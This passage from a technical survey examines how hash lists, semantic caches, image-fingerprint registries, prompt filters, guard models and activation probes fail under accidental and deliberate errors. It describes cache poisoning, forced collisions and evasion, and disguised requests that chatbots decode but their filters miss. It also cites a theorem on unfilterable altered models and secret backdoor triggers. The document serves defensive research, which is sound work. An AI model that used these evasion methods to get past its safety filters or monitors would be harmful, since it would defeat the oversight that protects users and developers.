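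One variant, which gave the model misleading background information, still got 14% of its answers past LaCache. When the researchers designed attacks specifically against LaCache, at most 4 of 200 prompts passed both checks. Answers that turned malicious only after the first 20 tokens reached the victim in 17% of attempts. Most of those answers gave the correct information first and often contradicted it afterwards, which might make a reader suspicious.

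The paper describes its protection as provable. The proof applies if the malicious answer differs enough in meaning from the correct one and the opening tokens reflect that difference. Liang and colleagues found that the first condition held for more than 95% of pairs in one of their attacks. They acknowledge that the proof does not cover subtle misinformation, but expect such attacks to be harder to carry out and of limited use to attackers.

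The extra check took about 69 milliseconds per query. The researchers estimate that LaCache would keep 73% to 97% of the computing savings of an ordinary cache.

### Searching the stored prompt

*Similarity Is Not Validity* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, September 2026) challenges LaCache on subtle misinformation. The team, which includes three of the researchers behind the original attack, observes that a poisoned prompt usually combines a version of the victim's question with extra text that produces the malicious answer.

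The defence deletes different parts of the stored prompt and measures whether the rest is closer to the new question. Deleting part of an honest rephrasing usually makes it less similar to the question, while deleting the malicious part of a poisoned prompt usually makes it more similar.

A legitimate prompt can also contain extra text, such as a request to answer briefly. The defence therefore also checks whether the deleted text seems to have influenced the stored answer, and rejects the match only if both checks flag a problem.

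Zhang, Yao and colleagues set each defence to reject about 5% of valid matches and tested it on roughly 800 poisoned entries for each of three attacks. Theirs blocked between 82.0% and 98.2% of the entries. The next table shows how often a malicious answer actually reached the victim:

| Attack | No defence | LaCache | Deletion check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent question reworded to elicit a wrong answer | 30.0% | 5.6% | 0.6% |
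| Question with a wrong answer attached | 80.2% | 44.9% | 2.6% |
| Malicious prompt with machine-optimised text | 91.6% | 0.0% | 1.4% |

In these tests, LaCache blocked only 39% of the poisoned entries in the first row and 37% in the second, far fewer than its paper would suggest. The first figure understates LaCache's effectiveness. Most of the reworded questions failed even without a defence, so there was no reason for a check of the answer to reject many of them. LaCache stopped about four in five of the reworded questions that would have worked.

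The result in the second row is a more serious problem for LaCache. The results probably differ because the attackers wanted different kinds of answers. Liang and colleagues included advertising, censorship and attacks on brands, which tend to read very differently from a correct answer, whereas Zhang, Yao and colleagues used wrong answers to factual questions. A sentence that misidentifies the highest mountain in the Alps may differ from the correct one by a single name, so the two embeddings can be very close. On an undefended cache, 80% of these attacks worked, so subtle misinformation was not especially hard to plant.

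The deletion check is also much faster, adding about 0.02 to 0.11 milliseconds per match, because it doesn't need a model to generate text. But it too has been tested mainly by its inventors, who also designed the reworded-question attack. The strongest of the attacks they adapted to their own defence succeeded in 8.7% of attempts, compared with 58.7% without the defence. The defence assumes that the malicious content is in the stored prompt, so it finds nothing suspicious to delete when the model gives a wrong answer to an honest question.

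### Wrong answers without an attacker

Natural collisions also occur in semantic caches, when two benign prompts match even though they need different answers. Zhang, Yao and colleagues replayed three public collections of prompts through a cache with a similarity threshold of 0.90. They counted a match as valid only if the collection's creators had grouped the two prompts together.

By this standard, 84% of matches were wrong among 63,796 prompts from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots. The figure was 86% for a collection of search queries and 47% for a set of classification tasks. Some wrong matches may still have returned a usable answer, because prompts in different groups can overlap.

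The earlier attack by Zhang, Liu and colleagues also used an E5 embedding model, with a threshold of 0.8. They called this threshold conservative because GPTCache's default is 0.7, but a stricter threshold already produced mostly wrong matches on two of these collections.

The deletion check does little to stop natural collisions. Based on the paper's totals, it rejected roughly 35% of the wrong matches on LMArena, 9% on the classification tasks and 3% on the search queries. It tests for malicious additions, and two benign questions about different topics may contain none.

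A safeguard that compares prompts with a blocklist of embeddings would use the same matching rule as a semantic cache. The cache experiments suggest that someone could make a harmless-looking prompt match a listed one, and that ordinary prompts would sometimes match by accident. Evasion should be even easier, because an attacker only has to move a prompt away from the listed entries, not towards a particular one. But none of these studies tested a blocklist, and an operator could choose a stricter threshold for a blocklist than for a cache.

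### Fingerprints for AI-generated images

Developers who store fingerprints (perceptual hashes or embeddings) of the pictures their models generate usually do so to recover a signed record of a picture's origin after a screenshot or website upload has removed that record from the file.

Interest in these methods has grown partly because of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable way. For systems on the market before August 2026, this requirement took effect on 2 December. The Act does not prescribe a technique or an error rate.

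A wrong match in a fingerprint registry attaches one picture's history to another. By forcing a collision, someone could make a genuine news photograph appear to be AI-generated. Young and colleagues call this kind of deception a reversal attack in their study for Microsoft.

One study examined 60 combinations of results that a checker might get from a signed record, a watermark and a fingerprint. Only 20 gave high confidence, and all of these depended on a signed record containing a cryptographic hash that matched the file exactly. Even a correct fingerprint match leaves some doubt, because a small edit can change what a picture means without changing its fingerprint.

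Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, measured how well look-up works with 21 kinds of fingerprint. They built a registry of 98,985 product photographs and made altered copies of 2,000 of them. The photographs were not AI-generated, but look-up works the same way for AI-generated images. For the main results, they set each threshold to allow one false match in ten million comparisons.

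At that setting, PDQ found 49.5% of the altered copies. DINOv2-B, a general-purpose image embedding, found 65.0%. The best method, which won a 2021 competition for detecting copied images, found 75.5%, but its developers had trained it on data licensed only for non-commercial use.

Nearly all the methods worked well on compressed and resized images, but their results differed widely on cropped ones. When a crop kept the central 70% of each side, PDQ never ranked the original first, while the smaller DINOv2-S did so 91% of the time. Every method performed poorly when the picture appeared inside a screenshot. The best one found 18% of the originals, and the perceptual hashes found none.

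At one false match per ten million comparisons, about 1% of unregistered pictures would match something in a registry of this size. To keep that share at 1% with ten million registered pictures, a service would need no more than one false match per billion comparisons. The benchmark was too small to measure a rate that low.

The catalogue's many near-copies, such as the same artwork on cases for different phones, caused even more trouble. The researchers removed or grouped them before calculating the main results. When they left these in as separate items, they had to tighten the thresholds so much that no method found more than 24% of the altered copies. An image generator often makes several similar pictures from one prompt, so its registry would probably need the same kind of grouping.

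### Attacks on the image registry

Kazempourradi and colleagues also ran white-box attacks on 100 registered pictures per setting. They limited how much each pixel could change on the usual 0–255 brightness scale. They used a slightly looser matching threshold for forced collisions than for evasion.

| Fingerprint | Altered copies found | Evasion, change of up to 2 steps | Forced collisions, change of up to 8 steps |
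|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 competition winner | 75.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SSCD, another copy detector | 71.2% | 100% | 97% |
| DINOv2-S | 61.2% | 100% | 36% |
| PDQ | 49.5% | 22% | 6%, with up to 16 steps |

The fingerprints that best survived ordinary editing were the easiest to attack. The researchers attribute this to how smoothly these networks respond to pixel changes, which helps them tolerate edits but also lets an attacker steer the result.

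PDQ resisted forced collisions well at these limits, but evasion succeeded for 97% of pictures once pixels could change by up to 8 steps. Jain and colleagues had succeeded less often even with a looser limit on visible change, but they didn't use PDQ's internal structure, and the thresholds may have differed. PDQ's advantage, that evading it requires visibly damaging the picture, therefore seems smaller against an attacker who makes full use of its public code.

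Stored fingerprints can also reveal information about the original images. A neural network trained to reconstruct small images from embeddings produced recognisable colours, layouts and types of object. Reconstructions from DINOv2-S identified the right original among 5,000 in 1.7% of attempts, about 85 times the rate expected by chance, while those from PDQ did so in 0.2%. Scrambling the DINOv2-S embedding into a shorter code with a secret key reduced identification to chance for anyone without the key, but the code found fewer altered copies, 51.9% instead of 61.2%.

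Combining fingerprints with watermarks improved coverage only moderately. A watermark called TrustMark survived in 62% of altered copies and DINOv2-S fingerprints identified 61%, but they often failed on the same copies, so at least one worked for 69%. Adding the watermark also changed one standard fingerprint, the ISCC Image-Code, so much that 62% of marked pictures no longer matched their originals, compared with only 0.3% for PDQ. A developer who uses both would do better to fingerprint each picture after adding the watermark.

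## Mathematical limits of hashes and cheap filters

The laboratory attacks defeated particular hashes, so a better hash might resist them. A proof can cover every hash or filter of a given kind, including those not yet built. But each proof depends on precise definitions and assumptions, which can leave out something that matters in practice, such as whether two pictures look alike to a person.

### Tolerance and discrimination

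Suppose a hash reduces each picture to a number between 0 and 100, and a listed picture has the number 50. Ordinary copies of it are equally likely to land anywhere from 44 to 56, and unrelated pictures anywhere from 0 to 100. A service counts a picture as a match if its number differs from 50 by no more than the threshold.

| Threshold | Copies missed | Unrelated pictures matched | Shift needed for the listed picture to evade | Shift needed for a picture at 60 to match |
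|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 75% | 3% | more than 1.5 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 50% | 6% | more than 3 | 7 |
| 6 | 0% | 12% | more than 6 | 4 |

The last two columns describe deliberate attacks. At every threshold their values add up to 10, the distance between the two pictures, so a service that makes evasion harder makes forced collisions easier by the same amount.

A hash that takes more measurements of each picture can move unrelated pictures further apart while keeping copies close. The survey *Digital Fingerprinting on Multimedia* (2024) describes tolerance and discrimination as "generally" inversely related. The qualification is needed because the trade-off is strict only for a given hash, and one hash can be better than another at both.

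Exact matching also cannot tolerate every small edit. Suppose each picture were a single number, and any two pictures that differed by 1 or less had to share a hash. Then 50 and 51 would share a hash, as would 51 and 52, and so on until every picture had the same one. The same applies to real photographs, since a slow cross-fade connects any two of them through a series of tiny changes. A useful hash must therefore change somewhere along the way, and a very small edit can change the hash of a picture near that boundary. Training could not have removed these boundaries from NeuralHash.

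A distance threshold avoids the chain, because 50 can match 51 and 51 can match 52 without 50 matching 52. But the threshold still creates a boundary.

### Small changes that matter

The one-number example assumes that distance reliably shows whether two pictures are the same. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) examines what happens to image classifiers when distance is not reliable. A classifier is too sensitive if its answer changes when people see no difference that matters, and too invariant if its answer stays the same when people see something new. In a hash, too much sensitivity allows evasion and too much invariance allows forced collisions.

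Researchers altered handwritten digits until people read them as different digits. For example, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5. They then tested a classifier with certified robustness, meaning a proof guaranteed that it would classify 87% of the test digits correctly under any alteration that changed no pixel by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. On digits altered within that limit, the classifier agreed with people only 60% of the time when a program had made the changes, and 12% of the time when people had made them by hand.

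The classifier kept its original answer, as the proof guaranteed, but the picture now showed a different digit. In general, the more robust the classifiers were to small changes, the more often they disagreed with people about these altered digits.

A limit of 0.4 is very loose, and digits are much simpler than photographs. The researchers chose digits because no one had achieved strong robustness on any other images. But they also give an example in which replacing the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple changed the pixels by the same Euclidean distance as adding random noise did. A pixel-distance threshold loose enough to accept the noisy goldfinch would also accept the pineapple.

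A distance $d$ agrees with human judgment if

$$d(x, x_1) < d(x, x_2)$$

whenever $x_1$ shows the same thing as $x$ and $x_2$ shows something else. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing such a distance is as hard as constructing a classifier that always agrees with people. Anyone who had the distance could label a new picture correctly by finding the closest labelled example.

Hash matching has the narrower task of deciding whether two pictures are copies of the same original. Even so, a distance threshold can separate copies from other pictures only if every copy is closer to the original than any other picture is. The result rules out an easy way to get a perfect distance measure, but it does not limit how good an imperfect one can be.

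### Hashes with a guaranteed comparison

Cryptographers have made more progress by replacing "looks alike" with an exact test, such as whether two bit strings differ in at most 30 places.

Computer scientists have long used locality-sensitive hashes, which tend to give similar items the same hash. The software picks a hash function at random from a large family. The usual guarantee is that the answer is probably right for any items chosen beforehand, but it does not cover someone who chooses each new item after seeing earlier answers.

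In *On the adversarial robustness of Locality-Sensitive Hashing in Hamming space*, Kapralov, Makarov and Sohler (2024) proved that an attacker who adapts to the system's answers can find a near copy that it misses with far fewer queries than random testing. If the system fails on a share $\delta$ of queries, random testing takes about $1/\delta$ attempts, while the number of adaptive queries grows only with $\log(1/\delta)$. For a failure rate of one in a million, $1/\delta$ is a million and $\log_2(1/\delta)$ is about 20, though the actual number of adaptive queries is some multiple of this. The proof assumes that the attacker knows the stored items and that at least one of them is far from all the others.

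Boyle, LaVigne and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Property-Preserving Hash Functions*, defined a hash that stays reliable under attack. It consists of a function $h$ that shortens its input and a procedure, Eval, that uses two hashes to answer a fixed yes-or-no question $P$ about the originals. The hash is robust if

$$\Pr\big[\mathrm{Eval}(h(x), h(y)) \neq P(x, y)\big] \le \mathrm{negl}(\lambda)$$

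even when an attacker chooses $x$ and $y$ after studying the full description of $h$. Here $\lambda$ is a security parameter, which designers raise to make attacks harder, and $\mathrm{negl}(\lambda)$ is a probability that shrinks faster than $1/\lambda^c$ for every constant $c$. This is a guarantee against white-box attackers, and it covers both evasion and forced collisions.

Wrong answers must still exist, because there are fewer short hashes than long inputs. The guarantee is only that nobody can feasibly find a wrong answer. It depends on the assumption that there are collision-resistant hash functions, where nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. Cryptographers widely rely on this assumption but have not proved it.

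Boyle and colleagues built such hashes for testing whether two strings differ in more or fewer places than a target number, with a margin around the target where either answer is acceptable. For a target of 100 bits and a margin of 10%, the answer must be right when the strings differ in fewer than 90 or more than 110 places. They also proved that no such hash exists for some simple questions. For instance, no hash shorter than the numbers themselves can reliably preserve which of two numbers is larger.

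Fleischhacker and Simkin eliminated the grey zone in *Robust Property-Preserving Hash Functions for Hamming Distance and More* (2021). Holmgren, Liu and colleagues, in *Nearly Optimal Property Preserving Hashing*, then made the hashes nearly as short as possible. They proved that a hash that can reveal whether two $n$-bit strings differ in at most $t$ places must have a length $m$ of more than

$$\log_2 \binom{n}{t}$$

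bits. For the 256-bit strings that PDQ produces, this means at least 130 bits at a threshold of 30. At a threshold of 90, which Prokos and colleagues used, it means about 235 bits, so there is almost nothing to save.

### From bit strings back to pictures

Adding a property-preserving hash to PDQ would not stop the published attacks. Its guarantee covers the comparison of bits, and a service that stores PDQ hashes already counts the differing bits without error. The attacks exploit the earlier step, in which the software turns a picture into bits.

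Holmgren and colleagues describe NeuralHash as essentially an attempt at a robust property-preserving hash for image similarity that turned out not to be robust. Other image-similarity hashes face the same difficulty, because proving robustness requires an exact definition of the question $P$, and nobody has an exact definition of when two pictures look alike.

Asghar, Zhang and Kaafar (2025), in *Property-Preserving Hashing for $\ell_1$-Distance Predicates*, applied the guarantee directly to pixels, which avoids the step from pictures to features. Their hashes can be compared to test whether the total brightening and the total darkening between two pictures both stay within set limits. They proved that a copy within those limits always matches, whatever the attacker knows, but they have no such proof against forced collisions. Using simulations and an unproved approximation, they estimate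 that two unrelated colour pictures of a typical size have less than a one in $2^{51}$ chance of falsely matching.

For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the hash is about 259,000 bits long, roughly a thousand times as long as a PDQ hash and 21% of the size of the uncompressed picture. At that length, it tolerates a total change of about 15,000 brightness steps across 150,528 colour values, or an average of a tenth of a step per value. Brightening the whole picture by one step out of 255, which nobody would notice, would produce a total change ten times the limit.

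The length grows in proportion to the tolerance, by about 17 bits per step. Allowing for that one-step brightening would take about 2.6 million bits, more than twice the size of the picture. Asghar and colleagues reduce the computing time by splitting the picture into 1,000 blocks. At a tolerance of 1%, each block takes 0.0128 seconds, so the whole picture takes about 13 seconds. Comparing one upload with five million listed pictures at that speed would take about two years of processor time, although many computers could share the work.

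A limit on pixel change also gives no protection for cropped or shifted copies, because almost every pixel in them has a new value. The proof is sound, but it covers a narrower set of changes than an ordinary perceptual hash is meant to tolerate.

### Compact lists that resist probing

Cryptography is more useful in practice when a service needs only exact matches. A Bloom filter is a compressed list that matches every listed item but occasionally matches an unlisted one. To store $n$ items with a false match rate of $\varepsilon$ per query, it needs at least about $n \log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits. For five million entries and a false match rate of one in a million, that is at least about 12.5 megabytes, compared with 80 megabytes for a full list of 128-bit hashes.

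The stated false match rate normally assumes that queries don't depend on earlier answers. Naor and Yogev (2014), in *Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments*, give the example of an email service that uses a Bloom filter to store approved senders. A spammer can open accounts, see which messages get through, and use the results to predict many other addresses that the filter will wrongly accept.

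In their definition of a resilient filter, an attacker chooses the list, makes a series of queries and then tries to name a new item that produces a false match. The filter is resilient if the attacker succeeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the stated error rate. Accidental matches remain possible, so someone who submits a million new items to a filter with an error rate of one in a million can expect about one false match.

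Naor and Yogev proved that resilient filters that save memory exist if and only if one-way functions exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them. Naor and Yogev's filter scrambles each item with a secret key before looking it up, so the only extra memory it needs is for the key. A 128-bit key would be a negligible addition to the 100 million bits in the example above. They also built a version that uses standard encryption hardware and runs about as fast as an unprotected filter.

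This protection depends on keeping the key secret. The proof assumes the attacker can see the filter's answers but not its memory, so the protection suits a list on a company's server much better than one on a user's phone. It also covers only false matches on exact items, so it does nothing to prevent evasion.

Scrambling also destroys similarity, so a service cannot scramble pictures before looking for near matches. The service can instead hash the pictures first and then encrypt the hashes. Boyle and colleagues showed that encrypting with a secret key can protect an ordinary property-preserving hash if the attacker can request hashes and comparisons but cannot see the code. As before, the guarantee concerns the distance between bit strings.

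### A theorem about cheap prompt filters

A guard model has to use little compute, because it runs on every prompt. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that if time-lock puzzles exist, some language models can't be protected by any prompt filter that runs much faster than the model. A time-lock puzzle is a message that anyone can lock quickly but that takes a set amount of computation to open, even with many processors working in parallel.

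The theorem concerns an ordinary model $M$, which takes time $t$ to produce each token, and a source $G$ of ordinary prompts. For every such $M$ and $G$, there exist an altered model $M'$ and a source $G'$ of disguised harmful prompts with three properties:

- $M'$ responds to a disguised prompt almost exactly as $M$ would respond to the harmful prompt inside it.
- $M'$ behaves exactly like $M$ on nearly all ordinary prompts.
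- No filter that runs in time $o(t^{\epsilon})$ can reliably tell the disguised prompts from ordinary ones, where $\epsilon$ is some constant between 0 and 1.

For any filter $F$ that is this fast, the last property means that

$$\big|\Pr[F \text{ blocks a disguised prompt}] - \Pr[F \text{ blocks an ordinary prompt}]\big|$$

is small, and shrinks towards zero as the security parameter grows. A filter that wrongly blocks 1% of ordinary prompts will therefore block only about 1% of the disguised ones. It could stop them all only by refusing nearly everything, an extreme form of the trade-off between missed items and false matches.

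The theorem also requires ordinary prompts to be varied and harmful ones to be rare among all possible messages, which is realistic for a public chatbot.

The cryptographic assumption is plausible but unproved. The summary of the theorem refers to time-lock puzzles in general, but the full proof uses one design from 1996. Its security rests on the assumption that nobody can shorten a long chain of calculations in which each step needs the previous result. *Optimization Modulo Integer Linear-Exponential Programs* (2025), a paper on an unrelated problem, calls this assumption well established. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer would break the 1996 design. Newer puzzles may withstand one, but Ball and colleagues leave open whether their proof works with those puzzles.

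### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem shows that for any model $M$, a dangerous variant $M'$ exists. It does not show that $M$ itself, or any model a company has trained, will respond to disguised prompts. *Lecture 18* (Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026), notes from an MIT course taught by Gluch, a coauthor of the theorem, likewise describes $M'$ as a newly constructed wrapper around $M$ and says that the result does not concern attacks on a fixed, honestly trained model.

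Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) went further than the theorem, reporting that the results "should always hold for any filter-based alignment system". That claim would require a proof about every model, but the theorem proves only that some unprotectable models exist.

Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model is contrived, but they argue that contrived weaknesses have often turned out to matter. Their example is a flaw in smart contracts on the Ethereum blockchain that looked theoretical until someone used it in 2016 to steal more than $60 million. An experiment by Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues, described in Quanta Magazine, provides some direct evidence. They disguised requests in a form that several commercial chatbots could decode but the chatbots' filters could not, and the chatbots gave forbidden answers. The experiment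 shows that, in practice, attackers can exploit a gap in ability between a filter and a model, but it does not confirm the theorem, because it used no time-lock puzzles.

The theorem applies most directly to a company that runs a model it has no reason to trust, such as one from an unknown developer, and relies on a separate filter for safety. Two further results by Ball and colleagues cover models that cooperate with attackers through a secret or public key. In those cases, any polynomial-time filter fails, even one slower than the model.

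Without such cooperation, the size of the speed gap matters. If $\epsilon$ were one half, a filter for a model that took a trillion steps would be limited to about a million. The theorem does not cover a filter that always takes a tenth as many steps as its model, since a tenth of $t$ grows faster than $t^{\epsilon}$. Because the theorem concerns growth rates, it gives no cut-off for a particular guard model and chatbot. Marinov and Fitzgerald add that the limit applies to sequential steps, so running many quick checks in parallel would not help.

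A filter as powerful as the model is not ruled out either, but it would be expensive. A company that trusted the filter could use it in place of the model. If the company did not trust the filter, it would have to make the filter safe as well.

### Output filters and model internals

A filter can also check the model's answer. Ball and colleagues proved that any model can be altered, and a standard of harm chosen, so that no efficient filter can recognise the altered model's harmful answers, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) restates this result in a more general framework, which makes it clear that the proof changes the definition of harm as well as the model.

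The result therefore applies only where harm is hard to recognise, such as in a business plan whose details subtly exclude certain customers. When an answer is obviously harmful, as with plainly written weapons instructions, an output filter is easy to build in principle. Such a filter could catch some harmful answers to disguised prompts that got past a prompt filter.

Ball and colleagues conclude that safety requires access to the model's internals, meaning its architecture and weights. Under the main theorem, however, giving a fast filter a copy of the weights would not be enough, because the filter still could not run long enough to solve the puzzle. A monitor that reads the model's internal activity as the model processes a prompt can instead use the computation the model has already done. The theorem does not rule out such monitors, but it does not show that they work either.

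*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) reaches a parallel result for pre-release testers who see only a model's outputs. If a model misbehaves on a random share $p$ of inputs, finding one such case with 95% probability takes about $3/p$ tests, or three million when $p$ is one in a million. Under cryptographic assumptions, a model can also have a secret trigger for bad behaviour that no feasible amount of this testing would reveal. Because these limits apply to output-only testing, the paper separately analyses tests that probe a model's internals.

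## Tests of guard models that screen stronger models

The theorem about fast prompt filters concerns specially altered models, so it does not predict how well a real guard model will perform. Measurements that developers have published since 2025 show which findings about hashes also apply to guard models and which are still only analogies.

### How a guard model resembles a hash list

Hash matching and guard models both take little compute, reduce content to something much smaller, and apply a threshold. They differ mainly in what they compare the content with.

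| | Hash list | Guard model |
|---|---|---|
| Output | a short code | a score or category |
| Test | the code is close to a listed code | the score passes a cut-off |
| Reference item | the listed original | none |
| Material nobody has listed | passes | may still score high enough to be stopped |
| Correction | add or delete an entry | retrain the model, or rewrite its policy if it reads one |
| Public example | PDQ | Llama Guard 4, gpt-oss-safeguard |

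Anyone can study a public guard model offline, as they can PDQ. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters and runs on a single graphics processor. OpenAI released the two gpt-oss-safeguard models in October 2025. According to OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, the final checker that protects that model is similar to gpt-oss-safeguard. Attacks on image hashes and semantic caches transferred best between similar models, so practising on the public guard might help someone defeat the private one, though this is only an inference from those systems.

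A picture altered to evade hash matching must still look the same to a person, whereas a request disguised to evade a guard model must still get a useful answer from the protected model. Disguise can make the answers worse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that two disguises lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%. But defenders can't rely on this loss. When OpenAI switched off blocking and tested the best disguise from its automated search, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks, compared with 83.6% without the disguise.

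Forced collisions have no exact counterpart in guard models, which have no list of items for an attacker to target. The nearest equivalent would be altering an innocent message so that the guard flags it. This seems possible, but the developers' tests focus on evasion and accidental false alarms.

### False alarms when harm is rare

The model card for Llama Guard 4, hosted by the chip maker NVIDIA, gives results from Meta's own test on chatbot answers. On English text, the guard flagged 69% of the unsafe answers and 11% of the safe ones. Its F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as

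$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

was 61%. This implies that about 55% of the flagged answers were really unsafe, and that roughly one test answer in six was unsafe.

Unsafe answers are probably much rarer in ordinary traffic. If one in a thousand were unsafe, the same guard would produce about 160 false alarms for each correct one. Any classifier has this problem when its target is rare, which is why an accurate hash can be unreliable on a service with very little CSAM.

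Developers who screen all of a chatbot's traffic therefore choose settings that allow far fewer false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, set most of their classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. At Google DeepMind, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, chose thresholds by giving each type of error a different weight. A false alarm on an ordinary prompt counted ten times as much as a missed attack, and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a harmless question about computer security.

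In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with deliberately cautious guard models. When they flagged a request, most often about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a weaker model answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure includes requests that the company wanted to divert, so it is not a false alarm rate.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported in August that a retrained classifier had cut the biology diversions by about 85%. Loosening the cut-off would also have cut them, but it would have let more harmful requests through. Retraining can reduce both errors, much as one hash can be better than another at both tolerance and discrimination. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests, but the announcement gives no figure for those it missed.

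A wider safety margin can be worthwhile for a more capable model. Anthropic chose a wider margin for Fable 5.1 because of the model's stronger cyber skills, although its safeguards still produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned that extra checks on a new model would sometimes block legitimate work, including defensive security work.

### Guards that read a written policy

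A conventional guard model learns the rules it enforces from thousands of labelled examples, without being given the rules themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a guard that takes two inputs, a written policy and the content to check, and reasons about whether the content breaks the policy. A developer can respond to a new kind of harm by rewriting the policy, without collecting examples or retraining.

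OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) tested the two versions on content labelled under several policies at once, and counted an answer as correct only if it was right under every policy. The larger version scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5-thinking, a much more capable general model. The scoring rule makes these numbers look low. A guard that was 93% accurate on each of ten independent policies, for example, would score about 48%.

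On ToxicChat, a public set of user messages to a chatbot, the guards had F1 scores of 79.3% and 79.9%, slightly below GPT-5-thinking's 81.0%. A small model trained for one task can nearly match a much stronger model at it, so size alone is a poor guide to the gap between a guard and the model it protects. These test sets were fixed, so the results do not show how the guards would perform against someone who adapts to their answers. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can do better than one that reasons from a policy.

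### Probes that reuse the model's own computation

A probe could narrow the capability gap between a guard and the stronger model it protects. A separate guard has to work out what a message means with less computing power than the protected model. A probe avoids most of that work because it is a small classifier trained on the protected model's activations, the long lists of numbers that the model's layers produce as it processes each token. If the model has decoded a disguised request, its activations may reflect the hidden meaning even where a weaker guard reading the same text would miss it.

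The simplest probe computes one score per token,

$$z_t = w^\top a_t + b,$$

where $a_t$ holds the activations at token $t$, and training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. Cunningham and colleagues estimated the cost for Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model. A probe on all of its layers needs about 377,000 operations per token, whereas running even the small Gemma 3 4B as a separate guard needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

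Training is harder than the formula suggests, because each label covers a whole conversation while the probe has to give a score at every token. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one becomes harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% score on the shared paragraph. The researchers instead averaged the scores over 16 tokens to get $\bar z_t$, then weighted each position's error by

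$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t)}{\sum_{s}\exp(\bar z_{s})}.$$

A position with an average score of 4 then counts about 3,000 times as much as one with a score of −4. The probe receives almost no penalty for rating the harmless opening as harmless, but a heavy penalty for a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless conversation. Averaging also stops a single odd token from triggering the probe.

The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded. The probe blocked attacks better than a small separate classifier and almost as well as a classifier three times that size, built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

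Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than either alone, and better than combining the two separate classifiers. The probe's scores were less correlated with the Haiku classifier's than those two classifiers' scores were with each other, which suggests that the activations contain information that the text classifiers do not use. This is the most direct evidence that probes help with the capability gap. But the attacks came from earlier tests, so they were not designed to defeat this probe, and the researchers used the same test data to choose the best mix of probe and classifier.

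A probe works only with the model whose activations it was trained on, and OpenAI trains and tunes its probes separately for each model. A hash list also works only with one hash function, but a probe is easier to replace because its developer can reuse the same training conversations.

### Inputs unlike the training examples

Steinebach's distinction between robustness to ordinary processing and security against deliberate attack is also useful for guard models. Kramár and colleagues measured both. They trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, using only short prompts and conversations, and then tested some of the probes on prompts of up to about a million tokens. They also tested probes against known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safeguards) and new disguises written by another AI model. They compared the probes with three Gemini models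 asked to classify the same prompts.

| Classifier | Harmless long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | New disguises missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe using the average over all tokens | 0.5% | 14% | 99% | 70% | 48% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring tokens | 82% | 10% | 0% | 8% | 39% |
| Probe using the highest ten-token average | 1.2% | 9% | 3% | 2% | 42% |
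| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.2% | 11% | 55% | 11% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 9% | 6% | 9% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 16% | 13% | 11% | 34% |

Averaging fails on long prompts because a short harmful passage barely changes the mean of several hundred thousand scores. Using the highest-scoring tokens solves that problem, but a long prompt offers many more chances for a harmless token to score high by accident. Longer hash lists cause more false matches for the same reason. The ten-token average largely solves both problems, and the researchers selected that probe for further tests.

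The better design helped much less against the new disguises. The selected probe missed 42% of them, about twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence. On their weighted measure of all errors, the selected probe scored 2.6%, better than Flash Lite's 3.7% but worse than Pro's 2.2% and Flash's 2.0%, so their description of their best probes as better than language models depends on the comparison.

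Guards can also be less effective in languages they were not optimised for. In NVIDIA's figures, Llama Guard 4 caught 43% of unsafe answers in multilingual text, compared with 69% in English. It also flagged fewer safe answers, 3% compared with 11%, so part of the drop may reflect a lower overall rate of flagging in other languages. Meta states that the model is optimised for English and does not support checking AI-generated images.

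### Passing suspicious cases to a larger checker

In staged screening, a classifier that needs little compute checks everything and passes suspicious cases to one that needs more. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra compute but does not cause a refusal, so the developer can set the first threshold much lower. Anthropic compares this to escalating a request to a manager.

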